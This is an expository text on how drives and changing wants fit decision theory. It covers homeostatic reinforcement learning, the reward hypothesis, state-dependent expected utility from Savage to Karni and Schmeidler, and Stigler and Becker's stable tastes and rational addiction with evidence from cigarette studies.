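Reinforcement learning also explains why people value money, since an agent learns to value whatever reliably leads to a fall in drive. To account for food delivered into a vein, Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce the drive, and uses that estimate as the reward. Food that the animal never tastes therefore gives no reward. With this change, the theorem holds only if the estimates are right on average.

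The model represents very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward for each meal, whatever the animal's need. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each meal adds K units, the agent behaves as if its set point were T/(2K) higher. A bonus of 4 on one-unit meals moves the effective set point from 10 to 12, so the agent keeps eating after it has had enough. The bonuses don't cancel when the rewards are summed, and without discounting every extra meal adds another 4 to the total.

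### Adding the drive to the state

Standard reinforcement learning methods use a Markov reward, one that depends only on the agent's current situation and action. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) recount a theorem that in any finite environment, there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no Markov reward can reproduce.

Suppose an agent passes a kitchen and then a canteen, and should eat in exactly one of them. A reward that depends only on the room and the action can't represent this preference. For eating only in the kitchen to score higher than eating in both, the canteen must give more reward for not eating than for eating. But for eating only in the canteen to score higher than not eating at all, the canteen must give more reward for eating. The conflict disappears if the agent's state includes whether it has already eaten.

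The drive-reduction reward also depends on history if the state describes only the agent's surroundings. A meal at the same table is worth 20 on one visit and 4 on another, depending on what the agent ate earlier. Keramati and Gutkin solve this in the same way, by combining the agent's internal state with the external one. Once the state includes the food level, the reward depends only on the present state and action.

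This makes learning harder. An agent with 100 possible locations and three needs, each with 11 levels, has 133,100 combined states to learn about. Keramati and Gutkin consider learning about every combined state nearly impossible in practice, but they point out that much of this learning is redundant, because the outside world changes in the same way however hungry the agent is.

How much of the past the state must record depends on the preferences. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest sufficient memory. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same external situation, give every future plan the same value, and remain equivalent after any further event that happens in both. For an agent that responds only to its food level, two small meals and one large one can lead to the same state. If the agent also gets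 bored with repeated dishes, the state must record which dishes it has eaten. Haskell's result requires dynamic consistency, among other axioms, but not expected utility, so a short memory does not guarantee that a sum of rewards will represent the preferences.

One can also derive the reward from a goal. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent whose goal is to minimise its expected final drive. It adds a running total, called the stock, to the state to represent the agent's deviation from its set point. Without discounting, the reward that serves this goal is exactly the fall in drive. With a discount factor α, the reward is D(now) − αD(next), and its discounted sum still telescopes, so only the initial and final drives matter. Keramati and Gutkin's reward lacks the α, so it is lower by (1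 − α)D(next), which penalises the agent for being hungry along the way.

### When preferences reduce to rewards

Keramati and Gutkin start with a reward and show how an agent that maximises it behaves. One can also start with an agent's preferences and ask whether any reward expresses them. Computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out exactly what the hypothesis assumes.

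The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee a reward of some kind. If u is the agent's utility over histories, the reward for an experience is the amount by which it raises u. These rewards telescope just as falls in drive do, but each may depend on everything that has happened to the agent. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same experience t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1:

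u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Utility satisfies u(th) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) if and only if all five axioms hold. The utility of a history is then a discounted sum of Markov rewards, and the discount may differ from one experience to another.

The fifth axiom allows an earlier experience to weaken a later preference but not to reverse it. An agent might prefer eating to resting after a missed meal, but resting to eating after a full meal. This violates the axiom if the agent's histories record only meals and rests, but not if they also record its hunger.

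Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, derives a similar formula from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. He then shows that the formula can fail when an agent combines objectives with different discount factors. In his example, each period of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and each period of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working for ever is worth 3.00, and playing once before working for ever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing for ever, which is worth 1.00.

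Pitis's remedy is to add a weight for each objective to the state and multiply it by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one period, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, against 2.68 for playing once more, so the agent keeps to its plan. An agent with several drives would need the same remedy if it discounted hunger faster than cold. But the weights make the agent's first preferences govern all its later choices, and Pitis doubts that this is desirable when preferences really change.

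Adding information to the state doesn't help if the preferences violate independence. Suppose an agent wants to do as much work as possible while keeping its average hunger at 5 or below. It prefers a plan with 1 unit of work and hunger 5 to one with 3 units of work and hunger 7, which breaks the limit. Suppose each plan is then mixed equally with a third that has no work and hunger 1. The averages are 0.5 units of work at hunger 3, and 1.5 units at hunger 4. Both are within the limit, so the agent's preference reverses in favour of the mixture with more work. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a similar example to show that a limit on an average can violate independence.

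An agent that regards any chance of starvation as equally unacceptable also violates the axiom. It prefers a safe plan to certain starvation, but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with a 1 per cent chance of starvation. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward can reproduce a goal of this form. Completeness rules out other goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward cannot express goals that the agent cannot compare. The drive formula already assumes that the agent can compare its needs, because it adds deviations in food, water and temperature into one number.

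### Drives in artificial agents

In the original model, the internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) lets the internal state drift continuously, so the agent has to keep regulating it. The paper also proves that the theorem holds in continuous time. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives artificial agents a reward proportional to the fall in drive and, in one condition, lets each agent observe its partner's internal state.

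Yoshida and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers had trained such agents to act on camera images and had used the method in physical robots. They also describe work by Dulberg and colleagues in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete over the next action. This division made learning more efficient in complex environments.

Yoshida and colleagues want to extend the theory beyond bodily needs, and they cite a proposal that people's financial goals act as set points for money. Keramati and Gutkin warned in 2011 against carelessly applying the model to money, because no known bodily system regulates money.

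## What does state-dependent expected utility show?

Most of the agents discussed so far know their odds, but someone planning lunch in the morning usually has to guess how hungry they will be at noon. Their plan depends both on how likely they think they are to be hungry and on how much food will matter to them if they are. State-dependent expected utility is the branch of decision theory for wants that vary with circumstances the agent is unsure about. Economists developed it mainly for insurance, since money may be worth more or less to people once they are ill, but it applies equally well to hunger. A fixed utility can usually accommodate such wants. It is harder to work out from an agent's choices which fixed utility it has.

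### Savage's framework

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of choice when the odds are unknown in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state is one way the world might be, a consequence is something that can happen to the agent, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) retells his example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook breaks the sixth egg into the bowl, the result is a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the omelette but leaves a saucer to wash, and throwing the egg away guarantees a five-egg omelette.

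Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his postulates, the agent ranks every act f by

Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

where P(s) is the agent's probability for state s and u(f(s)) is the utility of what f yields there. The preferences appear to determine P completely, and u up to the choice of scale. Nobody has to tell the agent any probabilities, because the theory extracts them from its choices.

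In this formula, a consequence is worth the same in every state. Two of Savage's postulates are meant to ensure this. Under P3, an agent that prefers one consequence to another outright still prefers it given any event it considers possible. Under P4, the size of the prize does not affect which event an agent would rather bet on. An observer can then infer the agent's beliefs from its bets. If an agent would rather win a prize when it rains than when a coin lands heads, it thinks rain is more likely than heads.

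This inference can fail when a bet depends on hunger. An agent may prefer a free lunch it gets only if it is hungry to one it gets only if a coin lands heads. It may think hunger is more likely than heads, or it may expect to want the lunch more when hungry.

### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty with Savage in a letter that the economist Jacques Drèze printed as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). A man loves his wife, who needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks her chances are even. If he can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin landing heads, he bets on her survival, because money would mean little to him without her. By Savage's method, his choice means that he thinks she is more likely to survive than the coin is to land heads.

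Savage replied that the description of the consequences was incomplete. The man wins $100 with his wife alive or $100 with his wife dead, and each of these consequences can have a fixed value across states. Savage had already made the same point in his book, using the example of a woman choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racquet for a picnic. The value of each item to her depends on where the picnic is, so the consequence should be described as a swim with friends, or as sitting on a beach with a useless racquet.

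Savage's reply recasts the outcomes in the same way as redescribing food as "food when hungry". Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart would allow this, since grief is a good reason to value money differently.

The problem comes from constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. Savage's proof assumes that one exists for every consequence. Gaifman and Liu point out that this is already hard to accept in the omelette example, because no act could make a six-egg omelette when the sixth egg is rotten. The redescription makes it harder to accept, because one constant act then yields "$100 with his wife alive" even in the state where she has died. Savage was willing to imagine this, and wrote that he could contemplate the lady dying medically and still returning to her husband in good health.

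Suppose an agent may be hungry or fed at noon, and there are three sizes of lunch. The redescription produces six consequences, such as "a large lunch while hungry". An act assigns a consequence to each state, so there are 36 acts. Only nine are possible, because a "while hungry" consequence can't occur when the agent is fed, or the reverse. With five levels of hunger instead of two, only one act in 3,125 is possible. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank all the acts, including the impossible ones.

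Gaifman and Liu remove most of these acts. For problems with finitely many acts, events and consequences, they show that two constant acts are enough, one better than the other. To value an act that falls between these two, they find an event for which getting the better prize if it happens, and the worse prize if it doesn't, is just as good as the act. But the probabilities still come from bets with the two prizes, so the observer will still infer the wrong probabilities if a prize is worth more in one state than in another.

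### Four ways a state can change a want

Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) develops Aumann's case into four versions. In each, x dollars are worth x to the husband if the operation succeeds. The versions differ in what money is worth to him if the operation fails. Hunger can change an agent's wants in each of these four ways.

Suppose a husband would be more cautious with money if his wife died in an operation, so he values x dollars at √x if she dies and at x if she lives. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can occur only if she lives. With a $100 prize, the bet on the one-in-ten event is worth 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 5. With a $9 prize, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5. He therefore changes his bet when the prize changes, which violates P4. Hunger would have the same effect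 if it made an agent more cautious in bets over food.

An ascetic husband would renounce the world after a failure and then value x dollars at −x, which violates P3. He would rather bet on something impossible than on failure, because the first bet never pays him any money. His bets therefore suggest that he thinks the impossible is more likely than failure. An agent that has eaten too much is in a similar position, because another meal would make it worse off.

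If the husband is devastated, no amount of money matters to him after his wife's death. His preferences satisfy every postulate, but an observer using Savage's method would infer that he thinks her death is impossible, since he never cares what he wins if she dies. Likewise, an agent that is full once fed won't give up anything for food it would receive only when fed, so the observer would infer that it never expects to be fed. The observer could avoid this mistake by also offering bets whose prize is something the agent still wants when fed, such as rest.

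Finally, a husband left downhearted by failure gets half as much from each dollar. He also satisfies every postulate, but the method assigns success a probability of 2/3 when he believes it is 1/2. This case is the most troublesome for anyone studying drives, because hunger often just makes food matter more, and an observer can't detect the error from the agent's choices.

### Two agents who make the same choices

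The error is possible because beliefs and stakes affect choices only through their product. Suppose utility may depend on the state, so that an act is worth Σ P(s)u(s, f(s)). Choose any positive number k(s) for each state, and define

Q(s) = P(s)k(s)/K, with K = Σ P(t)k(t), and w(s, x) = u(s, x)/k(s).

We multiply each probability P(s) by k(s) and divide by K so that the new probabilities Q(s) add up to 1. We also divide each utility u(s, x) by k(s) to get w(s, x). Then Q(s)w(s, x) = P(s)u(s, x)/K. Since K is the same for every act, the new probabilities and utilities rank all acts as the old ones did. By choosing k, a theorist can turn P into any other distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

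Suppose two office workers, Ada and Ben, will each be hungry at noon unless their morning meeting includes breakfast, which they can't influence. Beforehand, each must divide 17 canteen tokens between an account they can use only if hungry and one they can use only if fed. Having x tokens to spend is worth √x times the strength of their desire for food.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being hungry | 0.5 | 0.8 |
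| Strength of desire when hungry | 4 | 2.5 |
| Strength of desire when fed | 1 | 2.5 |
| Chance × strength, hungry | 2 | 2 |
| Chance × strength, fed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both workers value a plan with x tokens in the hungry account and y in the fed account at 2√x + 0.5√y, so they agree about every division. Both put 16 tokens in the hungry account and 1 in the fed account, for a value of 8.5. But hunger makes food four times as valuable to Ada, while Ben values food equally whether he is hungry or not. He puts more tokens in the hungry account only because he expects to be hungry. An observer cannot tell from these choices whether Ada has a drive or how strong it is.

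### What survives the rescaling

Rescaling multiplies the whole utility curve in a state by one number, k(s), so it can't change risk aversion within that state. The standard measure of risk aversion is −u″/u′, the rate at which the curve flattens divided by its slope, and k(s) cancels from it. If Ada and Ben are both hungry and each faces an even chance of 16 tokens or none, the certainty equivalent is 4 tokens for both, although the gamble averages 8.

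*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) cites a theorem on how far preferences determine v(s, x), the product of probability and utility. Any other function that represents the same preferences as a sum over states must equal c·v(s, x) + d(s), where c is positive and the same for every state, while d(s) can differ between states. The preferences therefore fix the curvature within each state and the trade-off between tokens in one state and tokens in another. They do not determine how much of that trade-off comes from belief and how much from desire.

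They don't determine d(s) either. If being hungry were unpleasant in itself, it would lower the value of every option in the hungry state by the same amount, and Ada would still divide her tokens 16 and 1. The food-and-rest agent's momentary preferences also did not determine this hunger penalty.

An observer can therefore learn from choices how fast an agent's returns diminish at each level of hunger, and whether hunger makes it more or less cautious. It is safest to hold hunger fixed and offer gambles with known odds, such as coin tosses, because bets on the hunger itself can mislead. Both workers think their division of 16 and 1 is as good as having 11.56 tokens to spend whatever happens. By Ada's even odds, the division averages 8.5 tokens, so she looks risk-seeking. By Ben's odds, it averages 13 tokens, so he looks risk-averse. Yet they make the same choices, and in each state her returns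 diminish at the same rate as his.

### Separating beliefs from drives

The simplest solution is to start with known odds. Karni and Schmeidler note that when the economist Kenneth Arrow studied insurance with state-dependent preferences, he was careful to assume objective probabilities. If the meeting includes breakfast half the time and Ada knows it, we can infer the strength of her drive from how she divides her tokens.

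When the odds aren't known, an observer might infer a person's probabilities from their bets by assuming that some prize has the same value in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the inferred probabilities depend on which prize the observer picks, using an example with two currencies and an uncertain exchange rate. Baccelli gives a simple version in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), adapted here to dollars and euros. Suppose a euro is worth one dollar in the first state and two in the second. Someone who cares only about dollars and thinks the states equally likely will be indifferent about which state a dollar bet pays in. They will treat a euro bet as though the second state were twice as likely, because a euro is worth twice as much there. An observer who assumes the dollar's value is constant will infer a probability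 of 1/2 for the second state, while one who assumes the euro's value is constant will infer 2/3.

The observer faces the same choice with food. If the observer assumes that a token always has the same value, Ada looks exactly like Ben. If the observer could measure the relief that each lunch brings and assumed that a unit of relief always has the same value, the calculation would give Ada even odds. But measuring relief requires evidence other than her choices among acts, such as how her body responds.

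Karni and Schmeidler instead ask what the agent would choose under probabilities that it does not hold. Suppose a football fan would go to the stadium if the forecast gave less than a 10 per cent chance of rain, and would otherwise watch on television. At 10 per cent the two options are equally good, so compared with watching on television, the loss from being at the stadium in the rain must be nine times the gain from being there in the dry. We can work out this ratio without knowing how likely the fan thinks rain is. If the fan then goes to the stadium without seeing a forecast, they must think the chance of rain is below 10 per cent.

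The same question distinguishes the office workers, because when told to suppose that hunger has a probability of one half, Ada still divides her tokens 16 and 1, while Ben puts 8.5 in each account. Karni and Schmeidler's consistency axiom requires the agent's preferences within each state to be the same under hypothetical probabilities as under its own. Their theorem then yields a single probability distribution, as long as the agent cares about something in every state. If the agent doesn't, comparing its hypothetical and actual preferences can still show whether it ignores a state because it gives that state zero probability or because it doesn't care what happens there.

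Later work reduced the method's requirements. According to *Subjective Probabilities for State-Dependent Continuous Utility* (1987), Karni, Schmeidler and Vind showed in 1983 that preferences under one hypothetical distribution are enough. The 1987 paper extends their result from lotteries to sums of money and bundles of goods. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem using an imaginary experiment that decides both the state and the prize, so no prize needs to have the same value in every state.

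Hammond returned to the problem in *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997). He gives each state its own set of possible consequences, which makes sense when one state is death or serious injury, and requires any consequence in more than one set to have the same value in each. For hunger, "lunch while hungry" would belong to one set and "lunch while fed" to the other, so no act would have to produce "lunch while hungry" when the agent is fed. But these two sets share no consequences, so the equal-value requirement doesn't connect them. Hammond connects them by letting the agent face hypothetical probabilities, and even choose among them.

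The weakness of all these methods is that some of the preferences they use could never show up as choices. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine a real choice between watching a game at the stadium in the rain and watching the same game at home in sunshine. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must use such preferences. The recasting over histories already depends on them, because it needs a ranking of every lottery over histories, including many that no plan could bring about.

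### When the agent can influence the state

Drèze looked for actual choices that would also reveal how much an agent values each state. He found them where the agent can influence which state occurs, which economists call moral hazard. In Karni and Schmeidler's example, a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. This choice changes the chance of dying on the way, so it shows how much the traveller values survival.

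Influence over the odds helps because it means the rescaling can change which plan is best. When the odds are fixed, dividing the value of every act by the same K makes no difference to the choice. To turn Ada's description into Ben's, we multiply her probabilities by 1.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. K is their sum, which is 1. Now suppose Ada can avoid the breakfast and so raise her chance of hunger to 0.6. The multiplied probabilities become 0.96 and 0.16, which add up to 1.12. The new description must then divide the value of every plan that involves avoiding breakfast by 1.12, while other plans keep their value. The two descriptions now predict different choices. Under the original description, Ada would give up as many as 4.6 of the 16 tokens in her hungry account to avoid breakfast, but under the rescaled one she would give up at most 1.6.

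Ada wants to be hungry because her utility doesn't penalise hunger. A penalty would make her less willing to avoid breakfast. An observer could separate this penalty from the strength of her drive by varying the number of tokens, which changes what the drive is worth to her but not the penalty.

Agents can influence their own drives, for example by eating, so Drèze's approach suits hunger better than the case of the husband, who can do nothing about the operation. This influence also makes bets harder to interpret. In Drèze's example, an archer who can win $100 by missing a target may miss it on purpose, so accepting the bet reveals little about how well he thinks he can shoot.

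Drèze and Rustichini went further in 2004, arguing that choices can separate probabilities from state-dependent utilities only to the extent that the agent can influence the states. Baccelli rejects this in his 2019 paper, arguing that the assumptions that let influence solve the problem also allow a solution without it. He also finds that the problem is worst for expected utility, contrary to the common view that it is equally severe for every theory of belief. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, likewise proves that many models that depart from expected utility determine beliefs and utilities uniquely.

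The office workers help show why. Suppose Ada thinks her chance of hunger is between 0.4 and 0.6, and judges each plan by the chance in that range that makes it look worst. Multiplying by 1.6 and 0.4 as before gives totals of 0.88 at one end of the range and 1.12 at the other. No single K can correct for both, so the rescaled description ranks some plans differently. But if Ada chooses this way, she no longer maximises expected utility when the odds are unknown. Her drive is easier to identify from her choices because they don't fit the kind of utility the recasting requires.

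In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) points out that even when agents maximise expected utility, a description that fits their choices may vary with the act they choose as well as with the state. Their bets therefore fit even more combinations of belief and desire than the rescaling alone allows.

### Doing without the separation

Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, accept that we can infer only the products of probability and utility from choices. Assuming that more money is always better, they drop P4, keep Savage's other axioms, and obtain a value for each amount of money in each state. An agent can learn from evidence without separate probabilities. If Ada and Ben notice something that is twice as likely when there will be no breakfast, each doubles the value of the hungry account relative to the fed one, and they still make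 the same choices as each other.

The products are often enough to describe an existing agent, because they predict what it will do as long as it can't influence the state. An engineer who wants to build a copy of the agent has to separate each product into a probability and a utility. Suppose the meeting includes breakfast half the time. The engineer studies Ada's choices, assumes that a token is always worth the same, and gives a machine Ben's utility. If the machine starts with Ben's beliefs, it divides the tokens as Ada does. Once it learns that breakfast appears half the time, it puts 8.5 tokens in each account, and on hungry days it has about half as much to spend as she does.

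## Can stable tastes explain changing wants?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar in everyone, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. On their approach, economists should avoid explaining how Ada divides her canteen tokens by saying that hunger changes her tastes.

Stigler and Becker objected that changing tastes can explain anything. If people buy more umbrellas, an economist can say that they have come to like umbrellas more, and if they buy fewer, that they like them less. Neither explanation risks being wrong, and an economist who accepts either one stops looking for other causes. They wrote that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom", whereas the effects of prices and incomes follow known rules, such as the rule that people buy less of a good when it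 becomes more expensive. They accepted that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it helped to explain.

### Consumption capital

Stigler and Becker assume that households use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately value, whereas in the usual theory people get utility directly from the goods they buy. For example, a listener produces musical enjoyment from hours of listening and an ear for music, which improves with use. This skill is a form of consumption capital, a stock that past consumption builds up or runs down and that affects how much a person gets out of consuming now.

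The listener's utility is U(M, Z), where M is musical enjoyment and Z is everything else. M depends on listening time and musical capital, which depends on past enjoyment and education. Enjoyment has no market price, but it has a shadow price, the cost of producing one more unit. As the listener gains experience, an hour yields more enjoyment, so the shadow price falls and the listener consumes more, even though U stays the same.

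Suppose a person has 10 free hours in each of two periods. At skill S, t hours of listening yield M = St units of enjoyment. Utility in each period is 2√M plus the number of hours left for other things. Skill is 1 in the first period, and each unit of enjoyment in that period adds half a unit of skill for the second.

| | Period 1 hours | Period 1 enjoyment | Period 2 skill | Period 2 hours | Period 2 enjoyment | Total utility |
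|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| Farsighted | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 23 |

The myopic listener chooses the best number of hours for the first period alone. Even so, the practice cuts the time needed for a unit of enjoyment from 60 minutes to 40, and the listener spends longer on music in the second period. The farsighted listener also counts the effect on skill. An extra unit of skill is worth an hour in the second period, so the skill gained from a unit of enjoyment in the first period is worth half an hour later, which reduces the net time per unit to 30 minutes. In the second period a unit takes 20 minutes. Enjoyment more than doubles, but the hours fall from 4 to 3, because some of the early listening was done to build skill. Stigler and Becker likewise conclude that time spent on music need not rise with experience.

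An observer could equally say that this person's taste for music grows. The value of t hours is 2√(St), or √S times 2√t, so someone whose liking for time spent on music had grown by a factor of √S would make the same choices. The same formula describes both a constant taste for enjoyment and a changing taste for hours. Adding the food level to the hungry agent's state had the same effect.

Consumption capital also complicates diminishing returns. Stigler and Becker quote the economist Alfred Marshall's view that a growing love of good music is no exception to diminishing returns, because the principle assumes that a person's tastes have no time to change. In the example, someone who listens for 5 hours in each period gets a value of 8.4 from music in the second period. Doubling only the second-period hours raises this to 11.8, while doubling the hours in both periods raises it to 15.5. Returns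 therefore diminish within a period, but only slightly when the person listens more in both.

Stigler and Becker call an addiction beneficial if past consumption raises consumption capital, as with music, and harmful if it lowers it. In their harmful example, each use of heroin makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose the euphoria from a dose falls from 4 units to 1, so that euphoria costs four times as much. The user's response depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of one half, the user cuts back from 8 units of euphoria to 4, but heroin use doubles because those 4 units take 4 doses, where 8 units used to take 2. With an elasticity of 1.5, the user would cut back to 1 unit and need only one dose.

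In Stigler and Becker's model, heroin use grows because the demand for euphoria responds little to its price. This reverses the usual account, in which addicts ignore the price because they are addicted. Time spent listening to music, by contrast, is more likely to grow if the demand for enjoyment responds strongly to its price.

### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, put the capital directly into the utility function. At each moment the person's utility is u(c, y, S), where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else and S is the stock left by past use. The stock grows with use and decays at a rate δ, so it changes by c − δS per unit of time. The person maximises

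∫ e^(−σt) u(c, y, S) dt,

where a higher σ means that the future counts for less. Stigler and Becker had argued that truly stable preferences leave no room for such discounting. Becker and Murphy let σ differ between people, and use the differences to help explain who becomes addicted.

They define a person as potentially addicted if using more now leads to using more later. It isn't enough that past use makes the next cigarette more attractive. A farsighted smoker also considers that a larger stock may make further additions to it more costly, which is a reason to cut down. Let a be the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the marginal utility of smoking. Let b be the rate at which the marginal value of the stock itself falls as the stock grows. Both take account of changes in other spending and in earnings. Near a steady level of use, the person is potentially addicted if and only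 if

(σ + 2δ)a > b.

Suppose δ is 0.2, a is 1 and b is 0.5. If a person's σ is 0.05, the left side is 0.45, so past use reduces present use. If σ is 0.15, the left side is 0.55, so past use increases present use. The more impatient person is potentially addicted, although the good affects both people's momentary utility in the same way. A completely myopic person is potentially addicted whenever a is positive.

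If the left side exceeds the right by enough, steady use becomes unstable. A person slightly below the steady level gradually gives up, while a person slightly above it uses more and more. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why people tend either to smoke heavily or not at all, and why strong addictions end abruptly. A temporary shock can also have a permanent effect. For example, a soldier under stress in Vietnam might have built up a large enough stock to stay addicted after coming home.

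Becker and Murphy argue that this theory differs from one in which tastes change in its predictions, not just its language. Most importantly, an expected rise in the future price of an addictive good should reduce its use today. Suppose the farsighted listener learns that each hour of music in the second period will mean giving up two hours of other activities. Skill will then be worth half as much, so the real cost of a unit of enjoyment in the first period rises from 30 minutes to 45. Listening in that period falls from 4 hours to about 1.8, while the myopic listener still listens for 1 hour.

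The prediction is the same for harmful addictions. A larger stock harms smokers, but it also makes their later cigarettes more enjoyable. Smokers who expect to buy fewer cigarettes next year will get less of that added enjoyment, so they have more reason to cut down now.

### Do smokers respond to future prices?

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, looked for this effect in annual cigarette sales per person in US states from 1955 to 1985. Their basic equation was

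Cₜ = θCₜ₋₁ + βθCₜ₊₁ − φPₜ + other influences,

where C is consumption, P is price, φ measures the response to the current price and β is the discount factor. If smokers are myopic, next year's consumption should have no effect in this equation. But a local change in attitudes could raise smoking in all three years and make them look connected. Becker and colleagues therefore used past and future prices and taxes to isolate the changes in consumption that prices had caused.

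They found that both past and future consumption raised current consumption. According to their estimates, a permanent 10 per cent price rise reduces smoking by 4 per cent at first and 7.5 per cent in the long run. A one-year rise reduces smoking by 3 per cent that year and 1.5 per cent the next. If smokers know about it a year ahead, they also smoke 0.7 per cent less the year before. The published version, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), also reports that the long-run response is almost twice the short-run response.

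These estimates are evidence against complete myopia, but they imply a discount factor of only 0.31 to 0.64. At the low end, smokers would care less than a third as much about next year as about this year. Becker and colleagues considered this implausible and suggested that the estimates understate foresight, because smokers can't predict prices exactly.

A more serious problem was that the method seemed to find addiction almost anywhere. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied it to national data from Canada. Their results suggested that people were rationally addicted to milk, eggs and oranges, and that milk was more addictive than cigarettes.

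Next year's consumption can appear to affect this year's even when nobody is looking ahead, because consumption of most goods changes slowly. Suppose each year's milk consumption differs from the average by 0.9 times the previous year's difference, plus a random shock. The best prediction of this year's consumption from last year's and next year's then gives each a weight of about 0.5. Using prices to isolate the real effects should prevent this false result, but in Auld and Grootendorst's simulations it often failed, even when only a small part of the variation in prices was itself a response to demand.

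Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, attribute the paradox to the equation. They derived another equation from the same theory, with next year's price in place of next year's consumption, and applied it to the same Canadian data. Only cigarettes passed their test. The estimated effect of next year's price was −0.14 for cigarettes, with a standard error of 0.015. For milk it was 0.285, with a standard error of 0.169, so the true effect could easily be zero.

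The result supports the theory less than it seems to, because the estimate for milk is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Dragone and Raggi also count an effect in either direction as evidence of foresight, because people might stock up before a price rise. This makes the test easier to pass than one that requires smokers to cut down in advance.

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, had already pointed out that smokers could seldom have known next year's taxes, because states enacted only 8 of the 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year before they took effect. When they repeated the earlier analysis with taxes in place of prices and a separate trend for each state, the effect of future taxes changed sign. They therefore used a better test of foresight, examining the months after a state had enacted a tax increase but before it took effect.

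Sales rose in those months. California announced in November 1988 that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January, and monthly sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December. But people may buy cigarettes without smoking them immediately. To measure smoking itself, Gruber and Köszegi used US birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include how much each mother smoked. After a state announced a tax but before it took effect, mothers smoked less, by about 1.8 per cent for a 10 per cent rise in the future price. The effect was similar when the analysis allowed for state trends. New mothers aren't typical smokers, but this is much stronger evidence of foresight than the annual sales figures.

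But people can have foresight and still be inconsistent. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model in which smokers give extra weight to the present, like the people Read and van Leeuwen described choosing chocolate over fruit. Both this model and Becker and Murphy's predict that smokers will respond to announced taxes, and the data did not show which was right. Other evidence suggests that smokers are inconsistent. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said that they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. In one programme, smokers tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette above their daily limit, a penalty that a consistent smoker would not need.

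Becker and Murphy's smoker has a single history utility, in which each history includes the stock. An inconsistent smoker, like the shopper who wanted salad at nine and cake at noon, has no such utility, whatever stock the theorist adds. The two accounts also imply different cigarette taxes. If smokers are consistent, the tax needs to cover only the harm they do to others, but if they are inconsistent, it should also cover the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that this raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

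### Capital invented after the fact

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2014), which borrows Stigler and Becker's title, reports an experiment on whether preferences are stable. The researchers changed people's opportunities at random, then examined whether this affected their competitiveness, confidence and attitudes to risk. Random assignment matters because people with different tastes would otherwise tend to seek out different opportunities. The results for risk and competitiveness were consistent with stable preferences that respond to circumstances, while confidence seemed to depend on past experience.

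A defender of stable tastes could reconcile the finding about confidence with the theory by arguing that experience builds up a stock of capital, which then affects confidence. If neither result could have counted against the theory, Stigler and Becker's approach has the same fault they found in explanations based on changing tastes.

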